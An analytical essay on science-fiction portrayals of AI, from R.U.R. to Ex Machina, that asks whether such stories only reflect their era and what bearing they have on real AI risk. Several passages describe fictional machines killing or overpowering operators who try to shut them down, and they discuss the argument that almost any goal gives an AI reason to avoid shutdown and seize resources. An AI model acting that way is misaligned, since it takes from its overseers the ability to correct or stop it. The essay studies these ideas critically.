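Humphrey (2010), in *The Evolution of the Robotic Other in Science Fiction Film and Literature*, reads the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* as oppressed workers. Domin, the company's director, promises that nobody will have to mine coal or slave over someone else's machines again. Alquist, the head of construction, answers that there was some kind of virtue in work and fatigue. Humphrey takes the exchange to show that Čapek disliked capitalism but also distrusted the Marxist paradise.

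Čapek explained *R.U.R.* in the London *Saturday Review* in 1923. Old Rossum, who invents the robots, wants to prove that God is unnecessary, while young Rossum only wants to manufacture. "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," Čapek wrote, and he meant modern industry.

Reading the play as a story about labour explains its ending less well. The robots cannot have children, and one of the humans has burned the only copy of the formula for making more of them, so their victory dooms them as well. Czech factory workers who overthrew their employers would face no obvious equivalent, because they could still raise families.

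Another part of the plot reflects its time but also makes sense without that context. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) quotes a speech describing how universities petitioned for limits on robot production, shareholders refused, and governments demanded more robots for their armies. Audiences who had just lived through the First World War knew about arms races. But the speech also explains how people might keep making a machine they have good reason to fear, and that explanation works even if the robots don't represent any group of people.

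### Computers in charge of the missiles

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus makes contact with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines use the missiles to force them to restore it, then merge and take control of the world.

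The Cold War is evident in the film's plot. As Hipple explains, the government builds Colossus so that a moment of human error cannot start a nuclear war. In its final broadcast, Colossus says that "The object in constructing me was to prevent war", and that it has done so.

The rivalry of the superpowers does not explain what the machines do, however. Colossus and Guardian merge, though they would be enemies if they stood for the United States and the Soviet Union. They promise to end famine, overpopulation and disease for people who no longer have any say in the matter, and Colossus tells its inventor that he will come to love it.

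Hipple finds the computers of the day a likelier source for this. In 1966, the year of Jones's novel, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published an account of ELIZA, a program that turned whatever a person typed into a question or a sympathetic remark. People who knew it was a program still asked to be left alone with it. That same year, a toy company was selling Dr. Nim, a plastic game worked by falling marbles, whose 22-page manual discussed whether machines can think. On television, the crew of *Star Trek* kept meeting societies that worshipped computers as gods, and Captain Kirk usually talked the computers into destroying themselves. Hipple thinks the writers were interested in how readily people submit to anything powerful enough.

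If he is right, *Colossus* does reflect the 1960s, but computers were among the things people worried about then, and had been for a while. Oxford University Press (2018) has collected British newspaper reports from the first years of electronic computing, in which journalists warned that thinking machines would take essential jobs and that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". When the public saw a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". These reporters were comparing two new inventions that both scared people, not using the computer as a symbol of the bomb.

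*The Terminator* (1984) has a similar background. Skynet, an American defence computer, becomes self-aware, decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. It sends a killing machine disguised as a man back to 1984 to murder the mother of the man who will lead the survivors. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, counts the military use of AI among the film's themes, and audiences had recent reasons to think about it. In 1979 and 1980 a training tape and then a faulty chip had caused false warnings of a Soviet attack, and in 1983 Ronald Reagan had proposed a vast missile defence system.

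James Cameron, who directed The Terminator, has traced the film to a dream he had during a fever in Rome, in which a metal skeleton came out of a fire. He may have added the nuclear war to explain the skeleton. The Cold War also doesn't fully explain the script, in which a soldier from the future says that Skynet saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". Americans in 1984 feared the Soviet Union and accidents, but neither fear is quite the same as fear of a weapon that regards its owners as the enemy.

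### The film with expert advice

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), five astronauts, three of them in hibernation, travel towards Jupiter on a ship run by a computer, HAL 9000. HAL reports a fault that does not exist, learns that the two waking astronauts plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew.

2001: A Space Odyssey reflects the time it was made, 1968, in its treatment of the Moon race and in the officials who keep a discovery secret. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, also consulted people who were trying to build intelligent machines. These included Marvin Minsky, who had helped to found AI as a field, and the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even cleverer one. Kubrick told the critic Joseph Gelmis that he wanted audiences to think about sharing the planet with machines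 as intelligent as themselves, because he believed they would soon have to do so.

Kubrick was extrapolating, as he said himself, and he had taken advice. This is a problem for the view that science fiction is only about the present. A defender can make the weaker claim that he showed the audience the future as it looked in 1968. But Kubrick was far too optimistic about the date, an error he could make only by forecasting.

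In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because its makers built it to report information accurately and officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Cold War secrecy explains why the writers thought of such an order, but an order to keep any secret would have caused the breakdown, because HAL could not obey it and still report accurately.

### The founder's house

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the founder of a search company invites a young programmer to his remote house to judge whether Ava, a robot he has built, has a mind. Ava wins the programmer's sympathy, gets him to help her escape, and leaves him locked inside.

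In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the founder of a search company builds the mind of a robot, Ava, from his customers' searches and teaches her facial expressions by secretly recording people through their phones. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American surveillance only the year before. Garland said in interviews that the unease he had in mind was more about technology companies than about machines. He has also credited a book on consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics in London who advised him on the script, so he too drew on research as well as the news.

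Concern about intrusive companies explains the house, the money and the spying. A story about such companies needs a product that watches people, but Ava also works out what her examiner wants to see and shows it to him, so the test measures his weaknesses instead of her mind. A critic could trace this to a subject older than the search engine, since Ava is also a woman whom a man has shut in his house. That reading is good, but it also shows how much choice critics have, because when one concern doesn't explain part of the plot, another usually will.

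### Four hopes and four fears

Five famous works are a poor sample, and they lean towards disaster. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, covered many more in a 2019 article. According to Baker, they surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They sorted the works by the hope or fear each expressed and arranged the results in four pairs of hopes and opposing fears. In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control of the machine or come to depend on it.

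In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal gave 1,078 people in the United Kingdom a one-sentence version of each story. They asked those who had heard of AI whether they had come across that story in the media or in conversation.

| Hope | Fear paired with it | Had heard of the hope | Had heard of the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine keeps people alive without limit | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 19% | 13% |
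| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more | 53% | 55% |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer it to one another | 16% | 20% |
| Dominance: AI makes a country's weapons stronger | Uprising: the machines become more powerful than people | 30% | 44% |

The question about uprising mentioned only computers becoming more powerful than people, so it cannot measure how many respondents had heard of a revolt. Cave and colleagues also admit that their wording for obsolescence overlapped with alienation, because it mentioned relationships as well as jobs.

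The pairs fit the five works well. Domin promises ease and delivers obsolescence, and with Colossus, dominance turns into uprising. But they fit works of 1920 and 1970 equally well, which is a reason to doubt that the concerns of either time produced them. In the description of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal offers an explanation that applies in any decade. To fulfil people's hopes, a machine would need humanlike qualities, and those same qualities would let it choose not to fulfil them. A machine that could do anything its owner asked could also overpower its owner. Anyone who thinks about such a machine for long enough may come to fear it, whether jobs are scarce or plentiful.

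The scheme groups stories by theme, so it can't show whether uprisings became more common in years when people feared a war. Testing the reflection view that way would require counts by date. The scheme also leaves open whose hopes these are. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* re-examines the same four pairs in terms of gender, and in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that most AI narratives are written for and by young white men. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) acknowledges a similar bias in the older works it reviews, from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* onwards, and suggests that this tilted them towards gloom. Such a bias would support the reflection view in an unexpected way, since the stories would then reflect a kind of author more than a time.

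### Japan and the friendly robot

Cave and Dihal limited their claim to the English-speaking West, so stories from there can be compared with stories from elsewhere. If stories about machines express the concerns of the society that tells them, societies with different concerns should tell different stories.

Japan is the usual example. Western stories are often said to show robots revolting, while Japanese stories show them as friends, above all Astro Boy, the heroic robot child Osamu Tezuka introduced in the early 1950s. People who draw this contrast tend to explain it by religion. They say that Shinto and Buddhism allow that objects may have spirits, while Christians suspect that anyone who makes an artificial person is trespassing on God's work, a suspicion shared by the nurse in *R.U.R.*

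*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection of essays that Cave and Dihal edited, covers stories from many parts of the world. In its chapter on Japan, which discusses Japanese engineers who try to build robots with *kokoro*, or heart, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White are wary of this contrast between Japan and the West. They treat it partly as something that engineers and companies use, not simply as a fact about two cultures. A company that sells companion robots has a commercial reason to say that its customers have always loved robots.

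The stories also don't fit neatly into a contrast between Japan and the West. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, and in Tezuka's comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being discovers what it is and leads the robots against the city. The West has also produced many friendly machines. Hipple describes Robby, the robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956), who cannot harm a human, and the loyal robot of *Lost in Space*, which was on American television at the same time as the false gods of *Star Trek*. In a study of attitudes to robots published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues questioned 467 people in seven countries and found that the Japanese were not especially positive and the Americans were the least negative. Their sample did not represent whole populations, so the study is only a reason to doubt the stereotype.

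Even if the contrast held up, it would not support the reflection view in its usual form. Shinto is many centuries old, so a reader could learn little about the Japan of 1952 from a difference rooted in it. Japan's recent history would be better evidence for the reflection view, because the government looked to technology first for recovery from the war and later for help with an ageing population.

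Nuclear weapons make a clearer comparison than religion does. Japan had more reason than any other country to fear them, yet Astro Boy runs on atomic power and is on humanity's side, and the best-known Japanese film about the bomb, *Godzilla* (1954), is about a giant reptile. Fear of nuclear war does not by itself lead writers to thinking machines. American stories did connect that fear with computers, and one likely reason is that the American military was using computers to defend against nuclear attack. From the late 1950s, its SAGE system processed radar reports and helped direct the country's air defences.

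### Chiang's argument about capitalism

The most influential recent use of the reflection view is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), which applies it to a superintelligence scenario rather than a film. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Ted Chiang is a science fiction writer best known for the story behind the film *Arrival*.

1. The AI that technologists fear pursues one goal and disregards everything else. His example comes from Elon Musk, who imagined a strawberry-picking machine that covers the Earth in strawberry fields.
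2. Technology companies already behave like this. They try to grow without limit and to destroy their competitors, and they lack the insight to ask whether they should.
3. Superintelligence is so vague an idea that it could take almost any form with equal justification. It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems that nobody else can follow.
4. So the particular form that people in Silicon Valley imagine must come from them. They have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

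He concludes that the danger they describe is unchecked capitalism in disguise, and that the machines that need to wake up are corporations. He draws on a saying, which Salon (2017) credits to Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism.

The description of the feared machine is fair. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that nearly all scholarly versions of the argument dismiss a robot uprising as fantasy and locate the danger in a machine's indifference to people rather than hatred of them. The comparison with companies is also fair. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts it in his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Companies and AI systems may both push hard towards a target that leaves out most of what people value. For example, people at Facebook know that users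 enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

But if the likeness is real, it supports the worry, because companies would then be evidence that something can pursue a narrow goal to harmful lengths even when it is made up of people who know better. Alexander points out that it is odd to use such a comparison as evidence against the worry. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole without concluding that astronomers are mistaken about black holes.

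The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that superintelligence could as easily take one form as another. The usual answer, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed, is that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers and none if it were switched off, so it would have reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off. If that is right, the supposedly harmless mathematician isn't a safe alternative to the strawberry picker, and technologists could have arrived at the danger without modeling the machine on themselves. This answer is a theoretical argument and could be wrong, but showing that it is wrong requires an argument about machines.

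Chiang's account of where the fear came from is also doubtful. Alexander objects that the fear did not begin with technology executives, since Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and the other early proponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was also outside the industry. In the 1860s Butler was writing about machines that might supplant humanity, and in 1965 Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines, well before there were start-ups. Alexander also criticizes this kind of diagnosis in general, saying that therapists who assume a patient is projecting tend to miss cases where her complaints about her husband are accurate.

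Several of Alexander's readers suggested a milder reading of the essay, in which Chiang was attacking capitalism and only borrowed the AI. On that reading, he can be right about companies whatever happens with machines. The two worries can also be the same, since companies competing for market share are the most likely to build a dangerous machine, much like Čapek's shareholders. But Chiang has since made the larger claim outright, in an interview that *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes. He said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most fears of technology. He has also argued directly against the idea that AI programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end, in a New Yorker article that Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein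 Show*. That is the right kind of argument for the purpose, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with Silicon Valley.

### A view that change and persistence both confirm

Chiang's larger claim covers nearly every machine feared since the first factories, and this breadth points to the main weakness of the reflection view. When the robot-revolt plot changes, critics say it has kept up with the times, moving from labour in 1920 to missiles in 1970 and search engines in 2014. When it stays the same, they say the underlying concern has lasted. A Royal Society report on four workshops combines the two claims easily. It traces the imagining of intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad* and says that the hopes and fears have developed along with the technology. Both statements are reasonable as history, but if change and continuity both count as support for the reflection view, no possible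 history of the genre could count against it.

A more cautious version of this claim has the same problem. Slocombe, in *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI*, writes that fictional AI reveals far more about people's attitudes to the technology than about its reality. To know that, one would have to compare the stories with both the attitudes and the technology. Critics have generally compared them only with the attitudes, and they could hardly have compared them with machines that did not yet exist.

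The strong version can be tested if its defenders commit to a prediction beforehand. Someone could take fifty stories about thinking machines, remove everything but the machine's behaviour, including names, costumes and political setting, and ask critics who don't know the stories to guess the decade of each. If the machine reflects its time, the critics should do clearly better than chance. If they can date the settings but not the machines, then something other than the concerns of the day shaped the machines. A similar test could compare stories from societies that had different worries and little contact with one another.

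In four films that span 46 years and reflect a space race, a nuclear stand-off and a surveillance scandal, machines react in much the same way to people who try to disable or restrict them. HAL kills when the astronauts plan to disconnect it. Colossus fires when the governments cut its line to Guardian. Ava escapes from a man who intends to wipe her memory, and in the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down. There are three possible explanations for this similarity, none of which depends on current events. Writers copy one another, which may be the whole explanation. The plot would also end early if the machine let people switch it off. Finally, Omohundro argues that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running.

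## Whether a story about the present can be right about the future

In film after film, machines turn on people who try to switch them off. If screenwriters are only copying one another, or keeping a plot alive, then the pattern has nothing to do with real computers. It is tempting to conclude that the films have no bearing on AI, and that the fear people take from them has none either. Written out, the reasoning is short:

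1. People fear AI because of science fiction.
2. Science fiction is about the time in which its authors wrote it.
3. Therefore the fear carries no information about the future.

Some people go on to say that the danger is unreal, which is a stronger conclusion and needs more support.

Whether people fear AI because of science fiction depends on the person. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* and read nothing about AI may have gotten the fear entirely from the film. Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good because Good had already written about machines that design better machines, so Good's fear did not come from Kubrick. Since people can fear AI for different reasons, a critic who attributes the fear to science fiction has to say whose fear they mean.

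Science fiction can be about its own time and still be right about the future. Even if Le Guin was right that novelists can report only what they have seen and heard, novelists in 1968 could see people building computers and trying to make them think. A novelist who described this faithfully was describing the early stages of something that continued for decades.

But even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them.

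### A belief and its origin

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by its origin. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said in 1890 that he had thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Some historians doubt the anecdote. If it is true, the dream was no reason to believe or disbelieve in the ring. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results, such as why replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms gives the same compound.

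Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief does matter. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that shows three and believes it is three. Then she learns that the clock stopped last week. She has lost her reason for the belief, so she should go back to whatever she would have guessed without the clock, rather than conclude that it isn't three.

A critic who traces a fear of AI to films can show only that the films are not evidence for it. A viewer whose entire case rests on *The Terminator* should give up that case and return to the estimate of the danger they would have made without the film. That estimate may be high or low, depending on what else they know about AI.

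### The same point in odds

Numbers make the argument easier to check. Someone who has read some of the technical arguments might think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain danger from AI is real. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies those odds by how likely the evidence would be if the danger were real, divided by how likely it would be if the danger were not real. Here the evidence is that studios have made many films about the danger.

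If studios would have made the films whether or not the belief is true, because murderous machines sell tickets, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 10%. Any other result assumes that the truth of the belief affects how likely studios were to make the films.

| Belief after taking the films into account | Odds | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | Such films are about 5.4 times likelier where the danger is unreal |
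| 10% | 1 to 9 | They are equally likely in both cases |
| 12% | 1.2 to 9 | They are 1.2 times likelier where the danger is real |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | They are about 3.9 times likelier where the danger is real |

A person who lowers their estimate of a danger from 10% to 2% because it "sounds like a film" is cutting the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49, a factor of about 5.4. That assumes a danger is about 5.4 times as likely to appear in films if it isn't real as if it is. Studios make many films about vampires, zombies and invading aliens, but they also make films about nuclear war, epidemics, earthquakes and sharks. Because most film monsters are imaginary, someone who knows only that a danger has appeared in a film has some reason to doubt it, but a person who reached 10% by studying the subject knows much more about it.

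Tripling the belief to 30% is no better. That would make sense only if studios responded to real danger from AI, but they were filming rebellious computers when no computer could have rebelled. Kubrick's advisers are a reason to put the ratio slightly above 1 for a few films, but a ratio of 1.2 would raise the belief by less than two percentage points.

All of this assumes that the 10% didn't come from films. If the arguments alone would have persuaded this person only to 4%, and years of watching films added the rest, then the person should return to 4%. People seldom know how much of a belief comes from films, so it helps to look at how a film can affect someone who never thought it was true.

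### Films as historical cases

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky described the mistake of treating an invented story as if it were an observed case. He coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the website that hosts many of his essays. He wrote in the 2007 essay that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half of his listeners first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

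He accused them of treating the films as historical precedent. When someone raised the possibility of building a very intelligent AI, someone else would reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened somewhere else, and they would ask whether history would repeat itself. He did not accuse them of believing the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date on which Skynet attacks.

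The fall of a real city-state can serve as a precedent because nobody arranged its causes to make a point, whereas Skynet attacks because Cameron needed it to. Stories without machines have the same limitation. According to RationalWiki's *Appeal to fiction*, the American judge Antonin Scalia defended the torture of terrorism suspects by asking whether any jury would convict Jack Bauer, the hero of the television series *24*. Bauer learns where the bomb is by torturing people because the show's writers have decided that the prisoner knows and will tell the truth. Scalia may have been making a point about how jurors feel, though, and a hero's popularity is some evidence of that.

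Yudkowsky caught himself making the mistake too. During a discussion, someone said that Vernor Vinge evidently did not expect connecting brains to computers to make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best guess about the future.

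Stories still have a little value as evidence after that correction. A novel by a mathematician who has thought hard about computers is weak evidence of what he expects, and it deserves less weight than his opinion would because he was also trying to entertain.

Films also influence which questions people ask. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures two armies and wonders which will win. Yudkowsky complained that nobody then asks how many different kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first AIs.

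He was mostly worried about people who learn the wrong danger from films, but people can also learn false comfort. In *2001*, an astronaut shuts HAL down by hand, and in *The Terminator*, the human resistance is winning its war. Anyone who infers from these films that people will always be able to stop a dangerous AI is relying on fictional evidence, and so is anyone who thinks AI must be safe because *The Terminator* is silly.

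### Why detail misleads

A novelist has to supply specific details even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodied the difference by writing an adventure story as a forecaster would. The hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody would read such a story for pleasure, so writers choose one definite detail after another, and each one makes the whole story less likely to come true.

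Here is a plot in five steps. The probabilities are invented, and generous.

| What happens | Chance, given everything above it | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| An army puts a learning computer in charge of its missiles | 80% | 80% |
| The computer does something that alarms its operators | 80% | 64% |
| The operators try to shut it down | 80% | 51% |
| It fires the missiles to stop them | 80% | 41% |
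| The survivors organise and fight back | 80% | 33% |

Even on these figures, the story is twice as likely to fail at some step as to come true, though a viewer who finds each step natural may feel fairly sure of the whole.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this mistake in a test of professional forecasters in the summer of 1982, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be likelier, but the forecasters who heard about Poland gave an average probability about three times as high, because the invasion helped them see how the break might happen.

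Yudkowsky also argues that most of the evidence needed to answer an open question goes into narrowing the possibilities to a handful. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so it takes about twenty bits to pick one answer out of a million, and only the last few of those bits are needed to choose among the final candidates. A person who begins by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. The Wachowskis, who wrote and directed the film, chose the capsules from an enormous number of possible futures and did not choose them by weighing evidence.

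Critics of AI risk can make the opposite mistake when they show that a plot is absurd and conclude that people will keep control of AI. Suppose people might lose control in ten ways, each with a 3% chance, and at most one of them can happen. The chance that people lose control is then 30%, and refuting one of the ten lowers it only to 27%. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that critics often attack the plots of films, and that some attribute those plots to researchers who have taken care to reject them. No researcher's case for worrying about AI depends on machines farming human bodies for electricity, as they do in *The Matrix*, so showing that this is absurd doesn't weaken any of those cases.

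### A bias towards good stories

Five years before Yudkowsky's essay, Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films and novels have shaped people's sense of which futures are realistic, people probably overrate the futures that make good stories. He called this the good-story bias. As an example, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without being replaced. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that outcome may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive back an army of robots.

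Bostrom recommended that people who suspect they are biased toward futures that make good stories should lower their belief in exciting futures and raise it in dull ones. He thought this might increase their overall estimate of existential risk, because many of the disasters that could end humanity would make poor films. A story needs surviving characters, so wars against machines on screen are usually ones that people could win. An AI takeover that succeeded before anyone noticed would provide too little plot for a film.

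However, many dull futures are also safe. No studio would finance a film in which AI systems do the accounts for a hundred years, break down now and then, and get repaired. If people should think whatever is too boring to film more likely than they do now, that applies to this future as well as to sudden extinction, and the bias is no guide to dividing the probability between them. Bostrom wrote only that the total would "possibly" increase. He also presented the bias as a supposition and described the psychology of risk as a messy field in which the data pointed both ways.

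His advice therefore helps more with comparing disasters than with deciding how worried to be overall. Someone who pictures a long war against robots should consider that war less likely and think more about people quietly losing control of AI.

### Wells's bombs and what Szilard made of them

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that AI much more intelligent than humans would kill everyone. They answer readers' objections in an online supplement. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, one of its entries, uses the example of H. G. Wells, who wrote about atomic bombs dropped on cities in *The World Set Free* (1914), three decades before such bombs existed. Wells was wrong about how they would work, since his bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once, but he was right about the general idea of a weapon that ran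 on nuclear rather than chemical energy.

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter urging the United States to try to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares ask their readers to imagine that Roosevelt had first come across the idea in Wells's novel and had thrown the letter away as science fiction. Roosevelt actually responded by setting up a committee on uranium. They conclude that science fiction writers are not prophets, "but they also aren't anti-prophets", and that people should usually ignore the fiction and examine the technology.

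Yudkowsky and Soares chose the example of Wells's atomic bombs knowing that the prediction had come true. Wells also wrote about a Martian invasion, an invisible man and a time machine, none of which has come true, so this one success doesn't show that science fiction is often right. Yudkowsky and Soares use it only to show that an idea can appear in science fiction and still be right, and it is enough to show that.

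The example is better than they make it, because of where Wells got his idea. He dedicated the novel to a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and said that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. Soddy had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactivity and knew that atoms held an enormous store of energy. A reader in 1914 who went to Soddy's book would have found a physical argument that had nothing to do with European fears on the eve of a war. A sceptic who dismissed the novel as an expression of those fears would have been right about the fears but would have missed that argument.

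Szilard recalled reading Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932. He said it impressed him greatly, but he regarded it as only fiction and did not start to wonder whether such things could happen. His widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, and the historian Spencer Weart published his recollections in 1978 as *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*. Popular accounts sometimes say instead that Wells gave him the idea for the bomb.

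Physics changed his mind. In London in 1933, he read that Rutherford had called talk of power from atoms moonshine. This led him to realise that if he could find an element that gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. The following March he sent a few pages of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, calling the rest of the book rather boring and suggesting that the writers might prove better forecasters than the scientists. He also applied for a patent on the chain reaction, but did not want it made public. He said he understood what it would mean: "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells."

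Szilard was recalling events from decades earlier, and may have made them neater than they were. Still, his account distinguishes between a story making an event seem more likely and helping a reader picture its consequences. Reading Wells did not make him think atomic bombs were more likely, but it gave him a picture of what they would do to cities, and he acted on that picture once he had an independent reason to think the bombs possible.

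### Scoring the forecasts

If single successes prove little, the failures should be counted as well. Holden Karnofsky describes an attempt to do this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people who predict the distant future are nearly always wrong. He had an interest in the answer, because he helped to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from AI. He commissioned the research firm Arb to examine forecasts by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He says he chose them by searching online for the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, to avoid picking people who were famous for having been right.

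Arb's researchers collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of the nonfiction the three produced. They searched the files for predictions, by software and by hand, and dropped those unrelated to technology. Scorers then judged whether each prediction had come true and rated how difficult it had been on a five-point scale, from something already widely known to something with no trend behind it at the time. Karnofsky's tables cover predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

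| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous | Same share for difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their telephones to read documents and passages from books, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that people could contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but he also expected robots all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have found it.

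Karnofsky calls the three collectively mediocre but not hopeless. Gavin Leech of Arb reached much the same verdict in the report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. It is hard to say more, because nobody knows what share an ordinary thoughtful person would have got right. The figures also depend on how one counts, and Asimov falls from 44% to 35% if ambiguous cases count as failures. The scorers had to judge how surprising a prediction would have seemed in 1950 when they already knew the outcome, and Karnofsky disagreed with one of their ratings.

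The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion about people who predict the future for a living. He went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that nobody whose predictions he could score got more than 10% right. Such scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. An admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil cited a list of his predictions and claimed that 86% had come true, but Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Karnofsky cites assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, which found that about half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 were at least weakly true.

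Luu noticed that forecasters with poor records applied one or two big ideas to every subject, while those with better records knew a particular subject in depth and studied their own past mistakes. He admits that he chose the better forecasters from memory, so this is only suggestive. But it fits Wells, who forecast best when he followed Soddy.

Arb took none of the predictions it scored from fiction, and a writer's plots can differ widely from his forecasts. In the same 1964 article that describes the telephones, Asimov wrote that robots in 2014 would be neither common nor very good. But in *I, Robot* (1950), he had given a family of the 1990s a robot nursemaid that could play hide-and-seek with their daughter. A scorer who treated the nursemaid as a prediction would have marked Asimov wrong about robots, though his forecast was right. According to Big Issue, another Asimov story, in which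 nobody would ever climb Everest, was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had climbed it.

So the scoring cannot show that films about AI are likely to come true, but it does count against the idea that science fiction writers have nothing worth hearing about the future. Leech, one of the scorers, says that he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised that it was true under a different name. A forecast can sound ridiculous because of its vocabulary, and people are often reacting to that when they say "it sounds like science fiction".

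### Warnings that people heed

Forecasts of disaster are harder to score than forecasts about telephones, because people may act to prevent the disaster. The science fiction writer David Brin calls some stories self-preventing prophecies. In a 2005 essay on George Orwell, he argued that *1984* frightened readers enough to help prevent the kind of state it described, and he saw *Dr. Strangelove*, Kubrick's film about accidental nuclear war, similarly. On this view, an author who warns of a disaster hopes to be wrong, and anyone who counts the warning as a failed forecast has misunderstood it.

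Brin is right about the logic. A warning claims that something will happen unless people act, so if they act and it doesn't happen, that doesn't count against the warning. But the same reasoning lets a writer claim credit whether or not the disaster comes, either for foreseeing it or for preventing it. To tell a successful warning from a mistaken one, a historian needs separate evidence that somebody behaved differently because of the story.

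For *1984* that evidence is thin. People who object to surveillance have quoted Orwell for decades, so he has certainly influenced how they argue, but we can't know what would have happened after 1949 without him. The Soviet Union banned the book and remained a police state, but it had been one before Orwell wrote, so its history doesn't help answer the question. The evidence for *The World Set Free* is better, because Szilard said what he did and why. The book's warning influenced his decision to keep a patent secret, but it did not prevent American aircraft from dropping atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in 1945.

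Brin's argument also applies to the long run of films about machine uprisings. The lack of an uprising doesn't show that the films were foolish or that they worked as warnings, because for most of that time no machine could have carried one out.

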